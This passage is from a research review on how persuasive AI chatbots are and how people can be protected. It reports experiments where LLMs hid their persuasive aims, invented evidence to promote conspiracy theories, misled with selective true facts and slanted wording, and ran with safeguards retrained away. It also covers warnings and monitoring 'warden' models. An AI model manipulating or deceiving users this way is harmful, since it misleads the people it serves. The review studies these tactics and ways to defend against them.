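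Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, how much the chatbot changed opinions was almost unrelated to how many signatures it won (the correlation was 0.05). In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the techniques. All eight strategies worked fairly well, so there was little variation in which to find a correlation.

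The LLMs changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, and got signatures mostly from people who did. A test of belief alone could therefore miss much of what a manipulator wants. A tutor that helps people defend their opinions would also do little to protect someone whom a chatbot pushes to act on opinions they already hold.

### Does the number of facts explain it?

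The leading explanation for AI's persuasiveness is that it can put many factual claims into a conversation. In the levers study, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion across strategies. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

In the contest with experts, persuasion also rose with the number of claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed-down one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for it, AI had no significant advantage over humans. The disappointing result of coaching fits this pattern, since the debaters added only about 1.6 claims per conversation, which would add half a point at the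 rate in the levers study.

It isn't clear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that matters to the listener. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims. Accuracy seems to make little difference. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). People who can't spot false claims as they hear them will need some other protection from a fast, confident persuader.

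But the claim-counting explanation doesn't fit every result. Chen and colleagues tested the levers study's instruction to give facts and found no overall benefit. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but GPT-5 won over 11.0% of people with the instruction and 20.4% without it. They had an LLM rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion techniques. The use of named sources and numbers was unrelated to how far people's opinions moved, while suggestions for action, such as calling a representative, had the strongest relationship. These ratings measured how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims the chatbot made. The chatbot may also have suggested actions because people were already being persuaded. Neither point explains why the instruction hurt GPT-5 so much.

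Chen and colleagues also question the evidence from experiments that ban an LLM from using facts, such as Lin and colleagues'. The ban may make the LLM worse at conversation generally, so persuasion may drop by more than the loss of facts alone would cause.

The number of claims therefore explains well how LLMs have changed opinions in most of these experiments. But it is a poor way to predict which instructions will work best with a new model, and it doesn't explain the petition results at all.

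### Do people argue less with a machine?

People may also resist persuasion less when they think they are talking to an AI. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), an LLM argued against participants' views on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that the LLM was a person. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more.

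Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something they think they can't persuade. Many participants thought an AI's position was fixed or that it couldn't really hold an opinion. Arguing strengthens people's views by making them come up with reasons for them, so people who don't argue are easier to persuade.

Three variations support this account. Tomaino reports that AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told people the AI could change its mind, and when they gave people the goal of persuading it. AI lost its advantage when people received a message they couldn't answer.

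Stanford University (2025) describes a study by Tormala and Lu that gives different reasons for the same openness. People were more receptive to opposing messages labelled as coming from AI, which they saw as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. Because the study used messages, its result doesn't depend on people declining to argue back.

Some evidence points the other way. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) reports that people were more critical of arguments in a debate when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved. In the conspiracy experiment with a supposed human expert, belief fell whether people thought they were talking to the expert or to an AI. People may argue with an AI when the format is a debate, or when they care more about the subject than about exercise times.

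People arguing less with AI can't be the whole reason it beat the experts, since nobody told participants which partner they had. But they could have guessed from the AI's speed, because people can't write 300 words in a second. Slowing the AI down made it seem more human (by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale) and also reduced the number of claims it made. If people argue more with a partner who seems human, this could be part of why the slower AI was less persuasive. Long, instant messages may also leave people less time to think of objections, whoever they believe is writing. It is therefore hard to tell from the contest how much of the AI's advantage came from making more claims and how much came from people arguing less. A cleaner test would independently vary the number of claims and whether people think their partner is an AI, and count how often they argue back.

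If Tomaino is right, getting people to argue back could be an easy way to protect them, and a tutor such as Forty already practises this with them. However, while objecting may strengthen a person's own view, it may also help the AI persuade them by giving it something specific to answer. MIT Sloan describes a study of 72 consultants who used GPT-4 for a business problem. When they questioned its answers, GPT-4 often argued harder for them, which the researchers call "persuasion bombing".

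### People who agreed to talk

Most of these experiments used text conversations that people had knowingly joined, usually for money. In Lin and colleagues' voter experiments, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. But participants in the contest weren't told whether their partner was human, and the LLMs in the petition experiments were instructed not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. Even in these studies, people had agreed to take part and to talk with the partner they were given.

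Outside a study, a persuader has to get someone to start talking and keep them talking. Participants in the contest typically talked for 14 minutes, a long time to discuss policy with a stranger. For reasons like this, Simon argues that AI's persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real-world influence. A hidden persuader inside an assistant that people already use would not have to win their attention, and users would have less reason to be on guard. But it might also have fewer natural chances to present a long list of political facts, so its effect could be larger or smaller than those in these experiments.

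## The same AI arguing for true and for false beliefs

If AI persuades people mainly with facts, it should do better when the facts are on its side. But the three researchers who ran the 2024 debunking experiment warned, as MIT Sloan reports, that the same technology might talk people into conspiracy theories. They later tested this as part of a larger team. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello et al.) describes four studies with 3,996 US adults, who each discussed a theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it.

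An LLM checked that each person's description of the theory showed real uncertainty. The researchers then kept only people who rated the theory between 25 and 75 on the 0–100 belief scale. Because everyone was undecided, the researchers could randomly assign each person to an AI that argued for or against the theory. If the AI had promoted theories to sceptics and debunked them for believers, any difference in results could have come from the people as well as the arguments.

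Except in the third study, the instructions for the two roles differed only in whether the model argued for the true or the false belief. Both told the model to argue as a confident expert and allowed it to invent evidence. The AI wrote most of the text. In the first study, it wrote about 820 words per conversation, while participants wrote about 120, and half the conversations ended within about five minutes.

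### Equal strength in both directions

The first study had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to remove almost all its safeguards. The AI raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant. One participant started out 49% confident in the theory about government "chemtrails" and ended up 99% confident after the AI cited supposedly classified documents and laboratory findings of metals in the air.

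For theories about the Kennedy assassination, promotion raised belief by about 14 points and debunking lowered it by about as much. For theories about manipulated US elections, promotion also raised belief by about 14 points, but debunking lowered it by only about 6, which was not statistically significant. Only 56 people chose the election topic, so this difference may be due to chance. Both kinds of conversation also slightly changed belief in theories they did not cover.

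In the second study, 814 people talked to the standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place. It promoted the theories as readily as the retrained version did, and about as effectively. Anyone who could write an instruction could therefore have used the ordinary product to promote them.

### Telling the AI to use only true claims

In the third study, Costello and colleagues again used the standard GPT-4o but no longer allowed it to invent evidence. They told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. The table shows the average change in belief and the average accuracy of the AI's factual claims, which an LLM with web search scored from 0 to 100.

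| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after promotion (points) | Belief after debunking (points) | Accuracy when promoting | Accuracy when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| Standard | about +12 | about −13 | 77 | 89 |
| Standard, true claims only | about +4.6 | about −11 | 90 | 91 |

The instruction made little difference to debunking but cut the effect of promotion by more than half, partly because the AI didn't really promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Often it started out in favour, then turned against the theory as it set out accurate information. These conversations lowered belief by about 14 points, which pulled down the average for the whole group.

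In the other 85%, the AI argued for the theory but was less persuasive. The averages imply that these conversations raised belief by about 8 points, roughly a third less than in the second study. The first version of the paper calls this a 67% reduction, but its figures suggest that 67% of the effect remained. A little under half of the overall drop therefore came from the AI changing sides, and the rest from its arguments becoming weaker. These conversations changed belief by 3.2 points less than similar debunking conversations did, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 6.1.

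A developer could easily add such an instruction, but the third study is only a first test of it. The researchers did not register that study separately and treat all its results as exploratory. They also recruited its participants separately, and these participants were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second study. Because people were not randomly assigned between the two studies, differences in the results could reflect differences between the participants. The instruction also would not stop someone who controls the model, since they could leave it out.

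### How true claims can mislead

A truthful AI still raised belief in conspiracy theories, which Costello and colleagues attribute to paltering, or misleading people with true statements. An AI arguing for chemtrails could point out that governments have sprayed chemicals from aircraft, that some weather-modification programmes were secret, and that air samples contain aluminium. Even if all of this is true, a listener might form a false belief because the AI left out that aluminium is common in soil and dust.

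The first two studies also suggest that the AI did not depend on lies to persuade people. In the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate, the version without safeguards raised belief by 13.4 points, about as much as it did overall. The standard version raised it by 9.7 points. However, the researchers did not randomly assign accuracy, and an AI can more easily be accurate when some evidence supports the theory.

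That points to another explanation for the remaining effect. Participants chose their own theories, and some chose ones that informed people take seriously, such as the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Someone who believes such a theory a little more after hearing good evidence for it has not necessarily been misled. The study can't show how much of the effect came from paltering and how much from fair argument.

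*Machine Bullshit* (2025) classifies paltering as a kind of "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that aims to influence people without regard for the truth. But when GPT-4o paltered, it had to avoid false claims while leading the listener towards the conclusion it was arguing for, so it could not have ignored the truth altogether.

LLMs can also slant true information when nobody tells them to mislead. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 LLMs 160 imaginary decisions, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each came with three facts in favour and three against. The models wrote one neutral summary and one on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to sign up.

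The models almost never dropped unwelcome facts. They tended to put favourable ones earlier and, above all, to change the wording. A cost of up to $8,900 might become "just $8,900". Depending on the model, an average of 15% to 30% of statements shifted from neutral wording to wording that served the goal. A reader who checked such a summary for false or missing facts would find nothing wrong.

Giannouris and colleagues did not measure how the summaries affected readers, so it is unclear how much this slant matters. The models also had only six facts to fit in, so they had little need to leave any out. An AI discussing the Kennedy assassination can choose from thousands of facts, so omission probably contributes more to the slant there.

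### Four newer models

GPT-4o was already old by 2026. In the fourth study, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,272 people to talk with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or xAI's Grok 4. They left each developer's safeguards on and went back to the instructions that allowed invented evidence. The newer models wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, twice as many as the standard GPT-4o did.

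When instructed to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it. This goes further than refusing, because the person gets a correction instead of the misleading argument. OpenAI's earlier model had promoted theories almost every time, so a developer's safeguards can change a lot between models.

Refusal rates also differ between developers. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade people on extreme subjects such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every persuasion request in the test. These results don't predict how each model treats conspiracy theories, because a model that refuses to promote terrorism may still argue that the moon landings were faked.

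GPT-5.2's behaviour makes averages across the four models hard to interpret. The planned analysis counted each conversation under the role the researchers had assigned, whatever the AI did. If three models raised belief in falsehoods by 12 points and the fourth lowered it by 12, the average effect of promotion would be 6 points. Truth would then seem to have a large advantage, even though three of the four models had an effect twice that size. Someone who wants to mislead people can choose the most willing model, so its effect matters more to them than the average.

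### Where the truth did better

Although promotion and debunking had similar average effects in the first two studies, debunking was more likely to change someone's mind completely. In the first study, 16% of people in the debunking group moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% in the promotion group. Promotion more often produced small changes, persuading many people that a theory might have something to it.

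The scale may explain part of this difference. People in the debunking group started at about 55 on average, so they had more room to fall than to rise. For example, someone who starts at 65 can drop by 40 points but can't rise by that much.

False beliefs were also easy to correct. After the promotion conversations, Costello and colleagues told people that the AI had probably misled them and had them talk to a second AI that rebutted the first one's false claims. Belief fell by 17.7 points in the first study and 14.6 in the second, both times to below where it had started.

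Victims of real manipulation rarely get the help these participants did. The participants learned within minutes that they had been deceived, and the AI that corrected them had the full transcript of the deception. Some may also have lowered their ratings to show that they were no longer fooled. The result doesn't show that false beliefs are easier to undo than true ones, because the researchers never tried debunking a theory first and then arguing for it. The immediate correction was ethically necessary, but it means nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted. The effects of debunking in the 2024 experiment lasted at least two months.

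The last advantage concerns what people would say in public. In the fourth study, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before the conversation and another one afterwards, and rated how likely they would be to share each. Five LLMs scored every post from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it). Costello and colleagues combined the two ratings:

public support = (post's score − 50) × likelihood of sharing

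A post that scores 80 with a 60% likelihood of sharing counts as +18, and one that scores 20 with the same likelihood counts as −18. The measure therefore changes when people become more willing to share their posts, as well as when they change sides.

Debunking had a much greater effect on these posts than promotion did. If that holds outside the experiment, AI could make people privately more open to a conspiracy theory without giving it many new advocates. People may find it more embarrassing to endorse a theory they only half believe than to dismiss one. But participants wrote these posts for a survey and nobody published them, so they didn't have to face their friends' replies. The four models' average also includes the conversations in which GPT-5.2 argued against the theory it was meant to promote, which would widen the gap between debunking and promotion.

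### How people rated the misleading AI

In the first two studies, people preferred the AI that misled them. In the first study, they rated the strength of its arguments 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the debunking AI, and said it gave them more new information. They also found it more collaborative, perhaps because it agreed with a suspicion they already had. They did not see it as more biased.

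Costello and colleagues say in their abstract that people rated the misleading AI more positively, but their pooled result favours the debunking AI. The preference seems to depend on the model and its instructions. People preferred the misleading AI when GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, and an AI that can invent evidence can always offer something new and exciting. The safest conclusion is that people's ratings don't reliably show which AI is misleading them. A company that trained its chatbot to get high ratings could reward misleading answers in some settings without noticing.

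### People who are surer of the truth

All four studies were about conspiracy theories and people who hadn't made up their minds. Two sets of experiments used quiz questions, which have definite right answers, and they help to show how far the results apply to other beliefs and to people who are more certain.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz. For each question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards either the right answer or the wrong one. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Honest advice raised this by 12.2 percentage points, and deceptive advice lowered it by 15.1. In a second experiment, with DeepSeek v3, honest advice raised accuracy by 8.3 points and deceptive advice lowered it by 17.5.

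Deceptive advice had the larger effect in percentage points, but someone who already gets 70% right can gain at most 30 points and lose as many as 70. Claude's honest advice achieved about 41% of the possible gain and its deceptive advice about 22% of the possible loss, so honest advice was more effective by that measure. Even people with money at stake followed a lot of false advice.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that how much more persuasive true answers are than false ones depends on how sure people are of their own answers. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, rated their confidence, and then discussed some of the questions with an AI or a human adviser. Among people who were 50% confident, the AI was about as likely to change someone's mind with a false answer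 as with a true one. Among people who were 90% confident, it was about 17 percentage points more likely to do so with a true answer. This gap arose mostly because people who were right became much harder to talk out of their answers when they were confident.

This may explain why Costello and colleagues found such even effects. The quiz scale runs from 0 (a pure guess) to 100 (certainty), so 50% confidence corresponds roughly to a belief of 25 or 75 on the conspiracy scale. The conspiracy studies allowed beliefs from 25 to 75, so nearly everyone in them was as unsure as the people for whom the truth had no advantage in the quizzes. It would probably be harder for an AI to promote the same theories to people who had good reasons to reject them.

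Knowledge could therefore protect people, which supports teaching them facts as well as techniques. Confidence is a poor substitute for knowledge. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study were wrong 45% of the time when they were at least 90% confident, although the researchers had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong. A lesson that made people more confident in all their beliefs would also entrench the mistaken ones.

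The truth may also help human persuaders more than it helps AI. In the same research, people arguing for a true answer persuaded 65% of those who disagreed, compared with 33% for a false one. For GPT-5 the figures were 78% and 63%, a gap that fell just short of statistical significance. The human persuaders did worst when they had to defend a false answer they had rejected themselves. The difference between humans and AI could be due to chance, but a plausible explanation is that people, unlike AI, find it hard to argue convincingly for something they don't believe.

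### Trust works in both directions

Costello and colleagues pooled all four studies to find out who changed their minds most. For each kind of person, they estimated the "swing", which is the rise in belief when the AI promotes a theory plus the fall when it debunks one. The swing was 5.4 points larger among people who trusted AI more, and these people moved further in both directions. If promotion and debunking contributed equally to the difference, higher trust would add 2.7 points to each effect.

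This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers had found no consistent link between trust and persuasion when they looked at the first three studies separately. But the pooled result fits the earlier finding that debunking conversations work better on people who trust AI.

The conversations also increased trust. In the first study, it rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale when the AI promoted a false belief and by 0.37 when it debunked one. An AI that corrects someone's false belief may therefore make them slightly easier for the next AI to persuade, whatever that AI argues for.

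Jones and colleagues found that an AI was much more effective at misleading people when it had a good record. In one of their experiments, the AI advised people on four questions and was right about all of them or none of them. It then argued against the correct answer that each person had been surest of. Among people who had been shown the correct answer after each earlier question, 67% of those with the reliable AI gave up their own correct answer, compared with 21% of those with the unreliable one.

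When people did not see the correct answers, the AI's record did not significantly affect how many of them it persuaded to switch to the wrong answer. The reliable AI persuaded 38%, and the unreliable one persuaded 48%. People had resisted some of the false advice on the earlier questions, but they did not conclude that the AI was unreliable. In another experiment, 83% of people who disagreed with the AI on the first question switched to its answer. People seem to trust AI highly at first and to lose that trust only when something shows them that the AI was wrong.

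Participants in Liu and colleagues' study were more cautious. After they had stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer that Claude argued against, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. They showed no such change towards human persuaders. Unlike Jones and colleagues' participants, they were paid for correct answers, which may have made them more alert to signs that their adviser was unreliable. Those who stayed confident when Claude argued against a correct answer may also have been more sceptical of AI to begin with.

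People need to trust an AI tutor enough to listen to it, but if that trust extends to AI in general, it also helps manipulators who use chatbots. The conspiracy studies measured trust in AI technologies "like ChatGPT" rather than in one particular chatbot, so trust that a tutor earns could plausibly carry over to others. High reliability ratings from users would not show that a tutor had protected them, and might even be a warning sign.

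A tutor could instead teach people to base their trust in an AI on checking its answers. It could argue for a false answer without warning, wait for the user to accept or challenge it, and then show them the correct answer from an independent source. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants who got this kind of feedback learned to discount an unreliable AI after only four questions. But each participant dealt with only one adviser, so the experiments don't show whether people who catch one AI giving false answers become warier of the next.

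## Warnings and live alerts against a persuasive AI

Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments discounted an unreliable AI after seeing the correct answers to four questions. A warning is quicker because it tells people before the conversation that the AI may be trying to change their minds.

Psychologists call this kind of warning forewarning. It uses the warning from inoculation but leaves out the refutation. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's 1994 persuasion knowledge model explains why the warning alone might be enough. People know something about how and why others try to persuade them, so once they recognise an attempt, they can treat the message as serving someone's goal rather than as neutral advice. They then examine it more closely and think of objections. Some also resist because they dislike the pressure, a reaction known as reactance.

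A warning should help most when people don't already suspect that something is trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) cites research on sponsored posts which found that disclosure adds little when the intent to persuade is already obvious. Chatbots look like a good case for warnings, since people in Tormala and Lu's study saw AI as less biased and less intent on persuading them. But disclosure can backfire. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites older research in which people gave biased advice too much weight after a disclosure, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

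### One paragraph of warning

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a one-paragraph warning that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information". The warning added that someone can prompt LLMs to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

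In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 talked to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the federal minimum wage. The LLM argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if they started near the middle. A random subset of participants saw the warning before the conversation.

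Across both studies, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1%, with a plausible range of 36.8% to 59.5%. The reduction didn't vary significantly between topics. On a 100-point scale, views changed by a pooled 8.4 points without a warning, and the pooled reduction from warnings was only 2.1 points. Dividing 2.1 by 8.4 gives about 25%, not 48%, because each average weights the studies and topics differently. The exact percentage is therefore less certain than the range alone would indicate.

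The 8.4 points may also include some change that the LLM didn't cause, as Orchinik and Rand acknowledge. People who start near one end of a scale tend to drift towards the middle when they answer again, and here the LLM was pushing them in the same direction. No group had an unrelated conversation, so the drift can't be separated from the persuasion. If some of the 8.4 points were drift, the warnings removed a larger share of the real persuasion than the calculation implies.

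Some participants in the second study were also told in advance which side the LLM would take. This more specific warning reduced the change by 3.5 points and the general one by 3.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The general warning's effect fell just short of statistical significance in that study. People can probably tell which side a chatbot is on after a message or two, so telling them beforehand may add little.

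The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI. Trust fell by an estimated 0.8 points out of 100, and a fall of more than about 2.4 points is unlikely given the data. This is encouraging for AI tutors, because people would stop using them if protection from one chatbot put them off chatbots in general.

### An AI label is not enough

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether knowing this protects people. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 about one of 60 policies, chosen because LLMs had been persuasive about them in Hackenburg and colleagues' levers study.

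| What participants saw | Average change in support (points) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

Labelling the chatbot as an AI had practically no effect, although 97.8% of the people who saw the label remembered it. At least 98% of people in every group already knew they had talked to an AI. Disclosing the chatbot's purpose cut the change in opinions by about half. People who knew the purpose reported more arguing back in their heads and felt colder towards the chatbot, but they weren't significantly angrier. This looks more like closer scrutiny than reactance. However, the researchers asked about these reactions only after measuring opinions, so they can't show that arguing back caused the resistance.

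Labels on products seem to have a similar weakness. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that, in two experiments with 2,012 people, marking products as "Sponsored" did not make the chatbot's persuasion apparent to shoppers. They may have noticed that a product was sponsored without realising that the reasons the chatbot gave for choosing it were part of the advert.

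The effect may have halved in both studies of political persuasion partly because people who had just read that a chatbot had been told to change their opinion didn't want to admit that it had succeeded. Orchinik and Rand's first study did ask people to choose which housing charity should receive $100, but this was only one of five questions in the combined score.

### Honest persuasion and the same warning

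Resisting persuasion is neither right nor wrong on political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, but it would do harm if the chatbot were correcting a dangerous rumour. Orchinik and Rand call this an open problem. They want warnings to make people more discerning, not just more sceptical, and have not yet tested how warnings affect persuasion that benefits people. They also caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories.

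In Costello and colleagues' *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds did not clearly weaken its debunking. This may mean that good evidence withstands scrutiny. But the experiment could have failed to detect even a halving of the debunking effect, and the notice didn't suggest that the AI might be misleading.

Honest campaigns could also lose goodwill. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the chatbot's purpose, people found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. But the disclosure also revealed that the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim. A health agency that was open about its chatbot's purpose would have no such secret, so it might lose less goodwill.

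### Learning how an LLM works

A longer lesson could explain where an AI's persuasiveness comes from. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built LLMimic, a 15-minute game in which players act as an LLM in training. Players first predict missing words, then imitate example answers, and finally pick which of two acceptable replies would earn a higher reward. Their score changes after each choice. They also see how stereotypes get into a model, write persuasive messages about losing weight, and learn how LLMs use emotional appeals and personal details.

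The researchers assigned 274 US adults to the game or to an 11-minute video about the history of AI. Each person then talked with a chatbot based on GPT-4o that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no particular reason, or recommended hotels while giving priority to "featured" ones. Participants knew they wouldn't really pay anything.

Players had 42% lower odds of doing what the chatbot wanted. Odds are the number of people who comply divided by the number who don't, so this doesn't mean 42% fewer people complied. If half of an unprotected group complied, about 37% of players would. The estimate is imprecise (the reduction in odds could be from 4% to 65%), and the experiment was too small to establish an effect in each situation separately.

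Players complied less in all three situations, including the charity appeal, and Fan and colleagues accept that the game may make people resist persuasion in general, including legitimate persuasion. They see some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity than non-players did ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). But the people who agreed to pay were not a random sample of each group, so the game may have changed who paid as well as how much. Players also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful, although it was promoting particular hotels. They may have fairly judged its recommendations useful, or they may not have noticed that it was steering them.

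It is unclear why the game worked. Players' ratings of their own AI literacy rose, but those ratings didn't predict who resisted. Trust in AI fell about equally in both groups. The game may have acted mainly as a long forewarning, since it told people that LLMs can manipulate, while the video was about history. Comparing the game with Orchinik and Rand's single paragraph would show whether the extra quarter of an hour adds anything, especially after a few weeks, when people may remember the game but not the paragraph.

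### Learning from being fooled

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* goes further than a game by proposing to let people experience AI's failures. They start out impressed, then suffer the consequences of an AI failure, and finally learn which tasks they can trust it with. On this account, relying on an invented citation prepares someone better than only hearing about them.

The supporting evidence comes from a programming course with 57 students and an AI co-teacher. One student let an AI design a whole application, which failed during a live demonstration. After that, the student designed the structure and wrote the tests, and left only individual functions to the AI. Another student received lavish praise from an AI for a statistical method, but a classmate immediately spotted a basic flaw in it. The student who had received the praise began asking the AI what was wrong with an approach before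 asking whether it was good.

These stories are plausible but anecdotal. The course had no control group and no validated measure of trust, and the teacher who observed the changes also devised the theory. A proper trial would compare students who experience failures, students who only hear about them, and students who get no lesson, then check their real decisions after a delay. Jones and colleagues' finding that feedback makes people discount an unreliable AI supports the general idea. But learning to check a chatbot that makes innocent mistakes may not prepare people for one that is trying to manipulate them.

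### A second AI that watches the first

Unlike these methods, a live alert offers people help during the conversation. In the DISARM experiment, 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as encouraging high-risk decisions when someone asked about managing money. About half used an ordinary chat window. After the chatbot's third reply, the others saw a notice that it could be manipulative. They also saw tags on replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and could open a tagged reply to see the suspicious words and the aim that the tactic might serve.

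Belief moved towards the chatbot's goal by 15.3 points in the ordinary window and by 3.3 points with the alerts, a 78% reduction. But the system didn't have to detect manipulation, because the chatbot planned its tactic before writing each reply and the tags came from that plan. A separate LLM classifier that read only the conversation agreed with the two human judges barely more often than chance, and the judges agreed only moderately with each other. So the experiment shows how well alerts might work with perfect detection, which isn't available outside a laboratory.

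The tags came with a plain notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, which may have mattered more than the tags. Similar warnings halved persuasion in other studies, but *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* doesn't test the notice separately. Every participant faced a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment also couldn't show how the alerts would affect people's responses to honest advice.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) provides a more realistic test. The "warden" is a second LLM that is given only the conversation. After each message from the chatbot, it either stays silent or sends the user private advice. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the warden and a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, as the manipulator. Each of 120 participants made four decisions, two with a manipulative chatbot and two with an honest one.

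People made the choice the manipulator wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was 45 percentage points for choosing an investment fund, 39 for giving a coding assistant access to files and 38 for picking a business strategy. The 19-point reduction for choosing a job candidate was not statistically significant. Some people would have made the bad choices without being manipulated, so the warden may have removed more than half of the manipulator's influence.

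The warden also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to reach the right decision with an honest chatbot. In the hiring task, it wrongly flagged ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment task, it flagged honest advice to aim for the best average return as possible manipulation, which encouraged some users to avoid risk even when that worked against their stated goal. The harm was less clear in the file task, where people tended to offer narrower access instead of refusing, which may be sensible even with an honest assistant.

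Besides warning users, a warden gives them a second opinion on their decision, which may account for part of its benefit whether or not it correctly identifies manipulation. A control group with a neutral second adviser would help separate this effect from the benefit of detecting manipulation.

### Before the conversation or during it

*AI Watchdog* compares advance teaching with live alerts in one experiment. Its 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. The chatbot slipped ten manipulative messages into otherwise helpful conversations, such as praise for a hotel with lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative. One pair of groups read a briefing on five kinds of manipulation beforehand. Another pair had an animated dog beside the chat. When a separate LLM classified a message as manipulative, the dog barked and showed a question meant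 to make the participant reconsider.

| Protection | Manipulative recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Alert that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alert that people had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable alert did significantly better than no protection, but this doesn't show that alerts work better than teaching. Each group had only 30 people, and the alert's lead over the briefings was about 6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The alert may also have made people less willing to follow any suggestion. The measure couldn't detect this because it covered only manipulative recommendations.

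Making people write an answer didn't help, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The researchers suggest that writing may have used up attention people needed to judge the message. The result seems to conflict with the idea that arguing back protects people, though participants wrote their answers to the dog, not to the chatbot. An alert that helped people raise an objection with the chatbot itself might work differently.

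Across all five groups, 80% of people flagged none of the manipulative messages, and the dismissable alert didn't significantly increase flagging. Flagging may understate what the alert groups noticed, since people may see little point in flagging a message that an alert has just pointed out. But the alert groups also didn't give higher ratings of how much manipulation they had encountered. A live alert can apparently change people's decisions without teaching them to spot later manipulation.

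People can apply advance teaching to any chatbot, but the effects of inoculation often fade within weeks. A live alert doesn't rely on memory, but it arrives only after the person has read the manipulative message. People read Orchinik and Rand's warning just before the conversation, so they had no time to forget it. *AI Watchdog* suggests that a short lesson followed by occasional alerts could combine these advantages, but its experiment had no group that received both.

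### False alarms and alert fatigue

In the AI Watchdog experiment, the classifier disagreed with the script on about 20% of messages. The experiment's figures for the dismissable alert imply about 13 alerts per person, about four of them for messages the script had marked as harmless. That ratio is tolerable only because more than a third of the messages were meant to be manipulative.

Suppose instead that 10 out of every 1,000 messages are manipulative. At the same error rates, the dog would bark at about 9 of them and about 224 harmless ones, so roughly 96% of its alerts would be false. Users would have good reason to ignore it, or would learn to distrust ordinary advice. A tool for everyday use therefore needs a far lower false-alarm rate than it would need to perform well in an experiment where manipulation is common.

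Specialised training may help. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes detectors trained on a large collection of replies from 15 LLMs. Some replies exploited a customer's distress or money problems to push a sale or another goal. The detectors distinguished exploitative pushes from other pushes with 79% accuracy from the reply alone, and 83% when they also had the customer's message. LLMs without this training reached at most 62%. The trained detectors did worse on a kind of vulnerability they hadn't seen before, which is a problem if manipulators can change their approach. Even 83% accuracy would produce many false alarms if manipulation were rare.

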